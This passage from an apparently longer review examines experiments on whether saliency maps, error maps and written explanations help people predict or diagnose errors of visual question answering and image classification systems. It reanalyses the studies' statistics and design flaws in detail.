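The researchers add that when they tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. A person who sees 50 examples, each with a vivid map, could easily form a wrong theory from them.

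### A large gain from maps combined with text

Park and colleagues built a system that answers a question about an image, highlights part of the image and writes a sentence to justify its answer. For example, when asked "Is this a healthy meal?" about a picture of a hot dog, it answers "no", highlights the hot dog and mentions it in its justification. They also built a version that names the activity in a photograph, such as mowing a lawn.

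The experiment tested whether these explanations help people diagnose the system by asking participants to judge whether it had answered the question correctly. Participants saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the system's answer. The system was right in half of the cases.

| What people saw | Questions about images | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
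| Text from a system without an explanatory map | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Explanation from a system trained on ordinary image descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Map and text from the full system | 70.0% | 80.5% |

These are the largest gains in any of the four experiments, but they may have little to do with understanding which image features the system used. The system generates text to justify its answer, so the text can reveal that answer. In one of the paper's examples, the system misclassifies an activity as vacuuming, highlights an object that resembles a vacuum cleaner and generates a justification for "vacuuming". A participant who knows the correct answer can see that the system was wrong by comparing that answer with the text. This would also explain why text helped so much with activities, where a phrase such as "pushing a lawn mower" practically names the label.

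The participants without explanations also knew the correct answer, so the comparison between the groups is fair in that respect. But people who use such a system usually don't know the correct answer.

We also can't tell from this experiment what the maps contributed, because nobody saw a map without text. For questions about images, the full system's explanations scored 8.5 points higher than those of the system without an explanatory map. Some of that difference may come from better writing. In a separate test, judges rated 45.1% of the full system's justifications as at least as good as a person's, compared with 40.1% for the system without the map. For activities, the figures were 38.2% and 21.4%. The experiment is better evidence for the combination of maps and text than for saliency maps alone, though Müller counts it as evidence that saliency maps are helpful.

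Park and colleagues report neither the number of participants nor a significance test. All eight scores are multiples of half a percentage point, so there may have been 200 judgments per condition. If so, the gain from 57.5% to 70.0% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 8.5-point difference between the full system and the one without the map would fall just short of statistical significance. The 4-point difference for activities could easily be due to chance.

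### A gain when the system was wrong

Alipour and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation in one experiment. They divided 90 people into six groups of 15, each of which worked for up to an hour. One group saw no explanations. The others saw one of the following:

- an attention map
- an attention map that people could redraw to see how the answer changed
- a map of whole objects, such as a person or a car, weighted by attention
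- labelled boxes around objects, a diagram of how the objects were related, and a short text
- all of these explanations together

People in the five explanation groups alternated between five cases with explanations and five without. After each prediction, everyone saw the correct answer, the system's top five answers and its confidence. The researchers left out yes-or-no and counting questions to make the answers less obvious.

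People predicted the system's success more accurately with explanations than without. The difference was significant overall (p = 0.0001) and when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001), but not when it was right (p = 0.061). This resembles the classification experiments, where maps mostly helped people anticipate errors.

The statistical test makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Alipour and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which assumes that the predictions are independent. But the 10,513 predictions came from only 90 people, and some people are better at the task than others. If people's true accuracy typically differs by seven points from a group average of 60%, the 4,124 predictions of the group without explanations contain about as much information as 630 independent ones. With only 15 people in each group, two or three unusually good participants could noticeably shift a group's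 average. The benefit may still be real, but an analysis that accounted for these differences would give a larger p-value.

It is also risky to conclude that explanations help only when the system is wrong. The p-value of 0.061 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it is weak evidence that explanations had no effect when the system was right. The researchers would have had to compare the two effects directly to show that they differ.

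Differences in practice could also have affected the result. Everyone received feedback, but people without explanations worked faster and made about 275 predictions each, while those with all the explanations made about 56. If practice helps as much as it did in the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, this difference would make the explanations look less useful than they were. But people who rush through hundreds of cases may get tired or careless, which would have the opposite effect.

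A more basic problem is that some of the explanations contain information the system never used. The labelled boxes, diagrams and text came from Visual Genome, a collection of images in which people have marked and described the objects. The researchers used the system's attention to select the most relevant of these human annotations. Participants could therefore read that a man is holding a frisbee even if the system never recognised the frisbee. The object maps also depended on a second network, which recognises objects but played no part in producing the answers. Only the two kinds of attention map came directly from the answering system.

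The gain over the control group appeared in every explanation group, including the one with ordinary attention maps. But the paper reports no separate test for that group, so the significant result can't be attributed to attention maps alone. Combining all the explanations was no better than showing fewer. In interviews, some participants said there was too much information or that the explanations contradicted one another.

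People who could redraw the attention map were more confident in their predictions than the other groups but less accurate than people who saw the ordinary attention map. The researchers suggest this is partly because redrawing the map changes how the system uses the image but not how it reads the question.

Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was before making their prediction. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the system was right, but with less accurate predictions when it was wrong. This pattern would arise if people found an explanation helpful whenever it looked sensible, and then expected the system to be right.

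### Why a sensible map makes people expect success

Ray and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how closely each attention map matched the areas that people need to answer the question. They used records from an earlier study in which people uncovered parts of a blurred image until they could answer. The researchers divided each image into 49 cells, ranked the cells by importance for the system and for people, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which they call the map's relevance.

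People predicted success more often when a map's relevance was high, which fits the theory that they compare a map with the one they would have drawn themselves. This strategy was reasonable but didn't work for this system, whose maps had an average relevance of 0.32 when it was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. For example, when the question was "What kind of truck is this?", the map highlighted the truck, which was necessary for a correct answer, but the system still answered "pickup" instead of "dump".

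The researchers also trained a second network, separate from the part of the system that answers questions, to produce maps that resemble human attention. These maps looked more sensible than the system's own attention maps, but they looked almost as sensible when the system was wrong (average relevance 0.54) as when it was right (0.57).

### How an error map works

An error map is meant to warn people that the system may misread the area it is looking at. Ray and colleagues made these maps in three steps:

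1. They trained the same second network to predict whether the VQA system would fail. This network receives the image, the question, the system's attention weights and its scores for the possible answers.
2. For a new image and question, the second network calculates a probability of failure.
3. Grad-CAM then highlights the parts of the image that most increased that probability.

For the truck, the attention map and the error map both highlight the vehicle. This suggests that the system is using the right part of the image but will probably misidentify what is there. If the error map highlights another part of the image, the system is more likely to answer correctly. The average relevance of the error maps was 0.21 when the system was right and 0.28 when it was wrong, a much clearer difference than for the attention maps.

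Four separate groups of people predicted whether the system would be right, with a bonus that depended on their accuracy.

| What people saw | System right | System wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64.0% | 49.3% | 57.2% |
| Standard attention maps | 63.2% | 49.6% | 56.9% |
| Attention maps selected for usefulness, with error maps | 59.5% | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| Attention maps trained to resemble human attention, with error maps | 65.2% | 55.1% | 60.1% |

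Standard attention maps made almost no difference to how well people predicted either right or wrong answers. For the third row, the researchers searched the system's many sets of attention weights for the one whose relevance differed most between right and wrong answers. People who saw these maps together with error maps anticipated 11 more errors in every 100, but also doubted more correct answers. In the last row, specificity rose by about 6 points and sensitivity didn't fall.

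The overall gain is about 3 percentage points, although the paper's abstract describes the improvement as "an expected 30%". Even this gain is uncertain. Ray and colleagues report no significance test for these scores. If every prediction were independent, the gains would be 2 to 2.5 times their standard errors, just enough to be significant. But five people judged each case, so the predictions were not independent and the real uncertainty is greater.

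The four groups also didn't judge the same set of cases. Judging from the published scores, the system was right in about 54% of the cases shown to the first two groups, 47% of those shown to the third and 50% of those shown to the fourth. Recalculating all the scores for the same mix of right and wrong answers still leaves a gain of about 3 points, but some groups may have had harder cases than others.

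No group saw error maps alone or either kind of improved attention map without error maps, so the experiment can't show whether the gain came from the error maps, the improved attention maps or the combination.

### A warning from a second network

An error map shows what the second network responds to when it predicts a failure, which may not be what caused the VQA system to fail. Ray and colleagues state that they aimed for maps that help people, whether or not the maps are faithful to the system. An error map may be useful mainly because it shows people that the second network predicts a failure.

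The researchers illustrate this possibility with fake attention maps that highlighted the centre of the image if the second network expected success and random places otherwise. They had developed an automatic score for how useful a set of maps should be, based on how much more relevant the maps are for right answers than for wrong ones. The fake maps scored 14.5, while the error maps scored 4.9 on the corresponding measure. The fake maps could help people predict the system's success, but they would reveal nothing about which image features it had used.

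The second network correctly predicted whether the system would be right in about 70% of cases, while people who saw its error maps did so in about 60%. Participants might have done better if the researchers had told them the network's prediction. None of the four groups was told this, so the experiment doesn't show that presenting the warning as a map is better than stating it in words.

Across subsets of cases, the automatic score had a correlation above 0.9 with how accurately people predicted the system's success. But averaging within each subset removes most of the variation between individual cases, so this doesn't mean the score can identify which particular maps will mislead someone.

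### How accurate newer models are

The systems in these four experiments are obsolete. People now ask questions about images with vision-language models, large language models that can also process images. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these models on 500 questions from A-OKVQA and 500 from VizWiz. A-OKVQA contains multiple-choice questions that require general knowledge, and VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

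| Model | A-OKVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 69.6% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 84.0% |

The best of these models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and newer models have since overtaken it. The scores for VizWiz may also be too low, because the official answers are sometimes too narrow. For example, GPT-4o said that a photograph of a city showed "downtown Toronto" and mentioned a bank's logo on one of the buildings. This counted as an error because the official answers were phrases such as "tall buildings" and "skyscrapers".

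GPT-4o's accuracy is well above the break-even accuracy of about 71% for the selected attention maps with error maps. If these maps changed people's judgments by the same amounts for GPT-4o on A-OKVQA, they would lower forecast accuracy by about 3 points. The other combination with error maps would still help, because it didn't make people worse at recognising correct answers, but the benefit would shrink to about 1.6 points.

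Newer models can still attend to the right object and give the wrong answer. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) tested whether ten models would correct a false statement about the image in their own written reasoning, using 3,000 items. They often accepted the false statement even when the image clearly contradicted it, including on items they almost always solved without it. They still attended to the relevant object while making this mistake, so an attention map would look sensible, as it did for the truck. Redirecting the models' attention didn't solve the problem, but further training on how to recover from such statements helped.

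### Judging an answer without seeing the image

Recent experiments usually show people the model's answer and ask whether it is right. This is closer to how people use these models than predicting an unseen answer is, but it is a different task because people can sometimes check the answer themselves.

He and colleagues made such checking impossible by hiding the image, as it would be for a blind user who has to rely on what the model writes. Participants saw a question, LLaVA's answer and its written explanation, and judged whether the answer was right, wrong or impossible to decide. Each condition had 30 people, who each judged ten answers, half of them wrong. The explanations could be persuasive even when false. In one example, the model wrongly answered that a photograph showed "noon" and cited shadows that supposedly proved the sun was at its highest point.

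Some groups also saw a score for the quality of the explanation. One part of the score, visual fidelity, is the share of details in the explanation that another model verifies against the image. The other part, contrastiveness, measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. The most successful version multiplied the two and presented the result as the AI's confidence in its explanation.

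| What people saw for A-OKVQA | Correct judgments, leaving out "unsure" | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Explanation and random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Explanation and quality score | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

The random score, used as a control, made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Any number that looks like a confidence rating may make people more sceptical. The real score reduced both kinds of mistake, which scepticism alone would not do.

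The benefit may come mostly from getting a second model's opinion. GPT-4o checked the visual details, and it is much more accurate than LLaVA, the model whose answers people were judging. As with the error maps, people received a warning from another model that had more information than they did. In automatic tests, two smaller models could also do the checking, but one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is also more accurate than LLaVA.

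Another experiment in the same paper tested written explanations on their own. People judged an answer without an explanation, then saw the explanation and judged again. In the pooled results from the seven groups that judged LLaVA's answers to A-OKVQA questions (2,090 judgments at each stage), people were willing to decide in about 29% of cases before they saw the explanation and about 76% afterwards. Their accuracy on the cases they decided hardly changed, rising from 59% to 61%. They may have decided the easier cases first, so the explanations could have helped somewhat with the harder ones, but nearly four in ten verdicts were still wrong after people saw the explanations.

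### Checking an answer against highlighted evidence

Explanations may be more useful when people can compare them with the original image. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about scanned documents. It first produces a heatmap of the parts that seem relevant, then draws a box around the predicted location of the answer, and finally reads the answer from the box alone. The box therefore reliably shows what the last step used, unlike an attention map.

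Seventeen people, most of them students, saw six documents with the system's answers, heatmaps and boxes. They judged 88% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong answers to be right. This is far better than anyone did in the four older experiments, but the test was much easier because participants could see both the answer and the document, so they could often read the correct answer for themselves. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the heatmaps and boxes helped. It also included only two wrong answers, and an obvious mistake in either would have made the system's errors look easy to catch.

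The boxes do have an advantage over the attention maps that Ray and colleagues tested, because they look different when the system is right and when it is wrong. On average, the box covered 70% of the correct area when the system answered correctly and 13% when it didn't. For one wrong answer, the box contained no readable text. Participants who saw only the explanations could work out the correct answer in 88% of cases where the system was right and 15% where it was wrong. But the system answered only about a third of the questions in one standard collection correctly, and a more accurate system might make fewer of these obvious mistakes.

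*PageGuide* (2026) compares people with and without a browser extension that highlights the evidence for an AI's answers on a web page. People with highlights correctly judged 86% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, compared with 71% and 60% for people without them. When the evidence was in images and charts, highlights raised overall accuracy in judging answers from 63% to 74%. They also reduced the time people took to confirm right answers from about 82 seconds to 71.

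People improved on both right and wrong answers, so the highlights did more than make them generally more trusting or more sceptical. The highlights showed people where to look, which saves effort on a long page. A highlight can do this even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer, as long as it leads the reader to a passage or picture that confirms or contradicts that answer.

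## Visual question answering: guessing games and judgements about objects

Some experiments tested a VQA system's explanations with guessing tasks instead of asking people to predict whether its answers would be right. In one, players asked a system questions to find out which picture it had picked. In another, people saw only an explanation and tried to work out which question the system had answered. These tasks could reveal benefits or harms of saliency maps that the prediction experiments missed.

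### Finding a hidden picture

Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Explain That?*, turned VQA into a version of Twenty Questions:

1. The system picks a secret image.
2. The player asks a question about it in ordinary language, such as "Is there a dog?"
3. The system answers. In some games, it also gives an explanation, either as visual evidence such as an attention map or as text.
4. The player uses the answers to rule out candidates and finally guesses which image is the secret one.

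If the secret image in this game shows a dog but the system says it doesn't, the player may rule out the right picture. An explanation could help by making the player doubt that answer.

The players were crowd workers. Those who saw maps also played sessions without explanations.

| Games | Won |
|---|---|
| Without explanations, all workers | 61.15% |
| Without explanations, workers who saw maps in other sessions | 64.92% |
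| With maps alone | 66.67% |

The paper reports that maps improved the win rate by 5.52 points, the difference between the last and first rows. But the workers who saw maps did better than average even without them. Compared with their own games without explanations, their win rate rose by only 1.75 points, or about one extra win in 57 games. About two thirds of the reported improvement therefore comes from comparing different workers.

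Players can also win more often without understanding the system better. Müller notes that maps helped less than explanations that showed related questions and answers. These could help players by giving them extra clues about the secret image.

In another version of the game, players could choose to see explanations, and they chose to more often as play went on. This suggests that they found the explanations worth looking at, but not that the explanations helped them win. If players mostly asked for explanations when an answer puzzled them, the hardest games would have the most explanations, and even useful explanations could look harmful.

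### Can players' ratings measure the quality of a map?

Ray and colleagues also report that explanations rated "helpful" significantly improved performance, while "incorrect" and "unhelpful" ones could make it worse than it was with no explanation. When most of the system's answers were wrong, a few correct explanations were enough to help.

Müller lists this paper as two studies. In one, maps helped only when they were excellent. In the other, good maps made no difference and bad ones did harm. The paper supports the broad pattern, but the two entries aren't independent evidence that quality matters, because the players' ratings of helpfulness and the independent ratings of correctness come from the same controlled games.

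The ratings also can't show that better maps caused the wins, because players may call a map helpful when the game is going well. Suppose maps have no effect, and players win 80% of 50 easy games and 50% of 50 hard ones, or 65% overall. If they call the map helpful in 40 of the easy games and 10 of the hard ones, they will have won 74% of the games with "helpful" maps and 56% of those with "unhelpful" maps. Helpful maps would seem to raise the win rate by nine points and unhelpful ones to lower it by nine, which is the pattern Ray and colleagues found.

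Independent ratings avoid part of this problem, since someone who isn't playing has no reason to rate a map higher because the game went well. But a clear, simple picture may still lead to both a correct map and a correct answer. Ratings also depend on how the map is drawn. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) found that people's judgments of how well a Grad-CAM map fits an object varied with the display style and with how the values were distributed across the map.

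A better test is for the experimenter to assign people good or bad maps. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) did this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, where people guessed the ages of faces with a model's help. The table shows how much the average error changed, in years, compared with people who guessed without the model.

| What people saw | Model accurate, people inaccurate | Model inaccurate, people accurate |
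|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| Prediction and strong map | −3.2 | +1.1 |
| Prediction and spurious map | −2.5 | +1.2 |
| Prediction and random map | −2.8 | +0.8 |

People did better when the model's predictions were good and worse when they were bad, whichever map they saw. The differences between maps were well within the margin of error. Müller suggests that people already knew where to look on a face, and that the hard part was estimating an age from the wrinkles. If so, even a perfect map would have given them little useful information.

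Baer and colleagues describe earlier experiments on other tasks in which incorrect explanations made people worse at classification, particularly non-experts. In one experiment, on architectural styles, people who had seen incorrect written explanations also did worse afterwards when they worked alone.

A correct explanation can also do harm if it accompanies a wrong answer. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) studied people who analysed chest X-rays with an AI system whose predictions and explanations both contained errors. Correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong, although explanations with a lot of incorrect information harmed performance when it was right. Good explanations are therefore most useful for deciding whether to trust an answer if they accompany only right answers, and wrong answers come with visibly bad ones.

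The quality scores that He and colleagues showed alongside written explanations worked in this way, because they came from a separate calculation and tended to be higher for right answers. Renaming the score on the screen, for example from "visual fidelity" to a general "AI confidence", hardly changed people's judgments. How closely the scores matched the model's actual chance of being right mattered more. It explained about 60% of the variation in people's accuracy, although the comparison covered only four kinds of score.

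### Why a plain map cannot show a relation

A saliency map can highlight the right objects without showing how the model related them to one another. To answer "Which shape is closest to the pink square?", for example, a model has to find the pink square, compare its distance from each of the other shapes, and pick the nearest. The saliency map might highlight the pink square and a neighbouring circle, but the map for "Which shape is closest to the circle?" could look the same.

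A saliency map based on gradients can miss interactions between objects. Suppose a model's score is x₁ × x₂ + x₃, where each x measures how strongly one object is present, and all three equal 1. A slight increase in any of them raises the score by the same amount, so the map would make all three objects equally bright. But x₁ has no effect if x₂ is zero, and vice versa, whereas x₃ contributes the same amount whatever the values of the other two.

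Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, developed a method called Taylor-CAM to show such dependencies. It first calculates the importance of each image region much as Grad-CAM does. It then calculates how much the importance of region i would change if region j changed slightly:

Sᵢⱼ = Σₘ ∂(importance of region i) ÷ ∂xⱼₘ

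Here the xⱼₘ are the numbers the network uses to represent region j. The method squares the result so that increases and decreases both count, and draws boxes around the pairs of regions with the highest values. In the formula above, the importance of x₁ changes with x₂ but not with x₃, so the method would box only the first two objects.

Lerman and colleagues give the example of an automated driver at a yield sign. The sign means "stop" if a car is passing and "go" if the road is empty. A plain saliency map can highlight the sign and the car, but it can't show that the sign's meaning depends on the car.

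The method can also miss relations. Suppose the question asks for the colour of the circle furthest from the pink square, and the two furthest circles are both blue. Changing the furthest circle into a square would not change the answer, so the method may not detect that the network used that circle.

### Guessing the question from the explanation

To test whether people could read these explanations, Lerman and colleagues used simple pictures of coloured shapes and a network trained to answer questions about them. Every question concerned one object, which had one of six colours, and took one of three forms:

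- Which shape is closest to this object?
- Which shape is furthest from it?
- How many objects have the same shape as it?

Ten people looked at explanations for 15 pictures per method. Without seeing the question, they guessed which object the question was about and which of three forms it took. The explanations were Taylor-CAM's four highest-ranked pairs, Grad-CAM heatmaps, or results from GLIDER, an earlier method for detecting interactions. If every explanation pairs the pink square with something close to it, for example, the question is probably "Which shape is closest to the pink square?"

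| What people guessed | Chance | Grad-CAM | GLIDER | Taylor-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 17% | 16% | 18% | 31% |
| The question, when it was "closest" | 33% | 44% | 38.9% | 76% |
| The question, when it was "furthest" | 33% | 14% | 38.9% | 55% |
| The question, when it was "same shape" | 33% | 30% | 23.8% | 48.3% |

The figures for the object are averages of the published scores for each colour. Chance is a fair baseline here, unlike in most of the other experiments, because someone who sees the picture but neither the question nor an explanation can only guess.

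With Grad-CAM maps, people identified the object about as often as they would by guessing. Their higher score of 44% on "closest" questions may only mean that they often guessed "closest". If people's guesses had nothing to do with the picture, their scores on the three kinds of question would add up to about 100%, however much they favoured one answer. The Grad-CAM scores add up to 88% and the Taylor-CAM scores to 179%. So there is no sign that the Grad-CAM maps helped people identify the question, although Müller counts this study among those where saliency maps brought some benefit.

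Lerman and colleagues attribute the poor results to the fact that a relational question makes several objects important at once. Grad-CAM gives similar weight to the object in the question and to those in the answer, so people can't tell which is which. People can also infer the wrong relation from a map. Two shapes that are both far from the pink square may be close to each other, and someone who sees them highlighted may conclude that the question was about closeness. This could explain why people scored only 14% on "furthest" questions.

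The maps may also have highlighted the wrong objects. In a separate check without participants, the researchers examined 20 pictures per question type for which the network had answered correctly. Grad-CAM's two most important regions included both relevant objects in 35% to 50% of the pictures, depending on the question type. Taylor-CAM's top pair matched both objects in 55% to 90%. People with Grad-CAM maps therefore often had incomplete information and also had to guess how the objects were related.

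Taylor-CAM's advantage is large, but its size is uncertain. The researchers apparently drew a different random sample of pictures for each method, since none of the Grad-CAM pictures had a question about a purple object. The percentages for both methods suggest that each kind of question appeared in only four to six pictures. Taylor-CAM also drew boxes around pairs, while Grad-CAM coloured the whole picture, and boxes may be easier to read.

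Plain maps can work even when relations between objects matter. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, showed 24 people a label followed by the most important 5% of a photograph, with the rest blacked out, and asked whether the two matched. Some photographs showed a single defining object, such as a lighthouse. Others showed offices and dining rooms, which people recognise largely by how their objects relate. With Grad-CAM, people responded about equally fast to the rooms (938 milliseconds) and the objects (980). With XRAI, a method that scores whole segments of an image, they took much longer for the rooms (1,210) than for the objects (962).

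Müller's later review cites this study as evidence that saliency maps are less usable when a class depends on relations between objects, but that was true only of XRAI. Viewers can see the relation in a patch that shows chairs around a table, but they can't tell from the patch whether the network used that relation, which is what people needed to work out in the experiment with coloured shapes.

### Right objects, wrong answers

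Someone who works out that a system compared the pink square with its nearest neighbour still doesn't know whether its answer was right. The network could pick the correct neighbour but mistake a circle for a square, just as the system in the error-map experiment highlighted the truck but named the wrong type. People in the experiment with coloured shapes weren't asked to judge whether an answer was right, so we can't tell from their scores whether relational explanations would help them anticipate errors. In ordinary use, people would also already know the question.

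The hidden-picture game depends more on the system's accuracy, because false answers lead players to the wrong image. But the win rate also depends on the difficulty of the pictures and the player's skill at choosing questions, so a player can win despite several wrong answers, or lose even when the system answers every question correctly.

Relational explanations may be more useful for finding rules that work on familiar images but fail on new ones. Lerman and colleagues trained a network on toy traffic scenes in which rectangles stood for cars and a red triangle for a yield sign. The network had to output "stop" when a scene contained both a car and a yield sign. Taylor-CAM sometimes paired the sign with a car, as expected, but in other scenes it paired one car with all the other cars.

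The researchers concluded that the network was checking that the scene had a car and that no car was red. Each object in a scene had a different colour, so if no car was red, the red object had to be the sign. This shortcut would give the wrong answer for a scene with cars but nothing red. The researchers drew this conclusion from the explanations and didn't report changing the scenes to confirm it or asking participants whether they could spot the shortcut.

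## Tests in which the decisive image feature is known

Researchers can be more certain which features a model relies on if they remove one it needs or add one it learns to use. They then know why the model succeeds or fails, and can check whether people identify the reason. With ordinary photographs, they can usually check only whether people predict the result, and people sometimes predict it correctly for the wrong reasons.

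### Removing colour from a system's input

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) made visual question answering (VQA) systems fail by removing colour from the images. They ran each system on a colour image and a greyscale copy, and kept only the questions it answered correctly with colour and incorrectly without. Some images were photographs, and others were artificial scenes of coloured shapes.

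The 160 participants always saw the images in colour and didn't know that the systems sometimes received grey ones. Half saw only the question and the system's answer, and half also saw a written explanation that the system had generated. For each of 32 answers, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the system recognises colours, shapes and materials, understands the scene, and is competent overall. If the explanations had revealed the fault, the rating for colour should have stayed low while the others rose.

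The table averages the published scores over the systems and image collections.

| Rating | Wrong answers (grey input), no explanation | Wrong answers, explanation | Right answers (colour input), no explanation | Right answers, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.74 | 2.20 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 | 4.44 | 4.42 |
| Recognises materials | 1.88 | 2.52 | 4.32 | 4.38 |
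| Understands the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 | 4.48 | 4.40 |
| Is competent overall | 1.71 | 2.05 | 4.48 | 4.29 |

When the answer was wrong, explanations raised every rating, including the one for recognising colours. People without explanations already rated colour recognition 0.26 points below the average of the other three abilities. With explanations, this gap grew only to 0.37 points, so they did little to help people discover that colour recognition was the missing ability.

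This wasn't because people believed the answers, since they recognised about 88% of the wrong ones as wrong without explanations and about 90% with them. But the explanations often mentioned colours that the system had not received. When asked about the season in a grey photograph, one system answered "fall", and its explanation was partly that the trees were green. A system can guess that trees are green, but a reader would naturally conclude that it can see colour.

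Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations make a system seem more competent regardless of how well it performs. Their figures support this only for wrong answers. For right answers, the average competence rating fell from 4.48 to 4.29, mostly because people rated the system by Park and colleagues lower when they saw its explanations. Explanations narrowed the difference in perceived competence between right and wrong answers from 2.77 points to 2.25.

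People had little chance to notice a pattern, because each person saw a mixture of systems and of colour and grey inputs rather than following one system that was consistently colour-blind. Removing colour may also have affected other abilities, since the systems had learned from colour images and a metal surface may be harder to recognise in grey. A low rating for recognising materials is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

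Nobody saw a saliency map in this experiment. A map would probably not have revealed the fault either, because it can't show whether the system received the highlighted trees in green or grey.

### Captions that compete with the picture

A written caption should be easier to find with a saliency map than a missing colour, because it occupies a particular part of the image. Even so, in the experiment from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, people comparing two concepts, the picture and its caption, were right only 52% of the time.

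The researchers added captions to pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them. For one network, the caption always named the object. For the others, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. A network that still did well must have learned to use the rest of the picture.

Fifty online workers judged either the network whose captions were always correct or the one whose captions were all random. In each of six tasks, they saw four images with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales. The maps came from SmoothGrad or from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients as a blank image is gradually changed into the actual one. If the 300 judgments were independent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so the maps could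 have helped a little but not much.

For cabs, both networks relied mainly on the picture. People who saw maps from the network with correct captions thought the caption mattered more, while those who saw maps from the other network perceived no clear difference. Whenever one type of map led people to the right conclusion, the other type did not. A developer who used only one type could therefore have been confidently wrong about which feature the network used.

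### Highlighted tags that a network ignores

People may misjudge captions because a map can highlight a conspicuous feature that the network doesn't use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a spurious feature (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class.

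The researchers tested whether a network relied on the planted feature by adding it to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the class with the planted feature, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

The researchers also knew where the feature was, so they could compare each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only that area. The table shows how similar the SmoothGrad maps were to the ideal map. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and the researchers treat scores above 0.75 as high and scores between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak.

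| Images | Tag, faulty network | Tag, normal network | Blur, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

For knees and dogs, the maps marked the tag almost as clearly when the network didn't use it as when it did. With maps that show the gradient at each pixel, the match for dogs was slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the tag. Müller describes an experiment by Achtibat and colleagues in which maps helped people recognise that a model relied on an artefact, but were less helpful for recognising that it didn't.

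The maps were worse at revealing the blur. The blur covered the whole background, so even if a map highlighted the background, viewers could not have told whether the network was responding to the blur or to whatever was behind the dog. How much worse the maps were is uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives a score of 0.84 instead of 0.20 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

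Maps are better suited to a fault in which the background predicts the label, because a map can mark the background and viewers can easily see what is there. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in their training images against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network was right on 97% of images that showed only sky or bamboo. The researchers compared 15 kinds of map with a reference map made from the background alone, and the average similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98.

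### Whether people reject a faulty model

A developer who sees a highlighted background must still decide whether it is a reason to reject the model. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two tests of such decisions that Ribeiro and colleagues ran in 2016. In the first, people saw a faulty model's predictions, with or without explanations, and researchers measured whether participants trusted the model and identified its wrong reasons. In the second, people chose between two models with similar accuracy, only one of which was faulty. The second test is better at ruling out general suspicion, because becoming more sceptical of both models doesn't make someone more likely to choose the right one.

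Adebayo and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and saliency maps. They rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The table shows the reported median ratings for three of the five kinds of model.

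| Fault | Plain gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned from some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Of the other two models, one had random weights in its top layer and the other was given dog breeds it had not learned. Participants rejected these models too, but mainly because they saw wrong predictions. They also relied on the predictions to reject the model trained with wrong labels. None of these three faults has a particular location in an image, and the maps gave little sign of them. For example, the map for a mislabelled training image looked much like the map from a network that had learned the image's correct label.

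People made much use of the maps only for the background fault. Most said that the map didn't highlight the part they had expected, yet some still recommended the model. They may have reasoned that a model that usually gives the right answer is good enough to sell. The participants could also recognise many dogs themselves, and the researchers note that people might rely more on maps for images they can't judge.

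Everyone who gave these ratings saw maps, so we don't know how they would have rated the models without maps. The 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues included a comparison without maps, and also tested whether it helps to know in advance about a possible spurious feature.

### People who know what to look for

In that experiment, 200 people judged whether a classifier of dog breeds was ready for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features and told the other nothing. Participants saw one of four things:

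- predictions alone
- predictions with SmoothGrad maps
- predictions with the training images that had most influenced them
- predictions with results from TCAV, the method introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*

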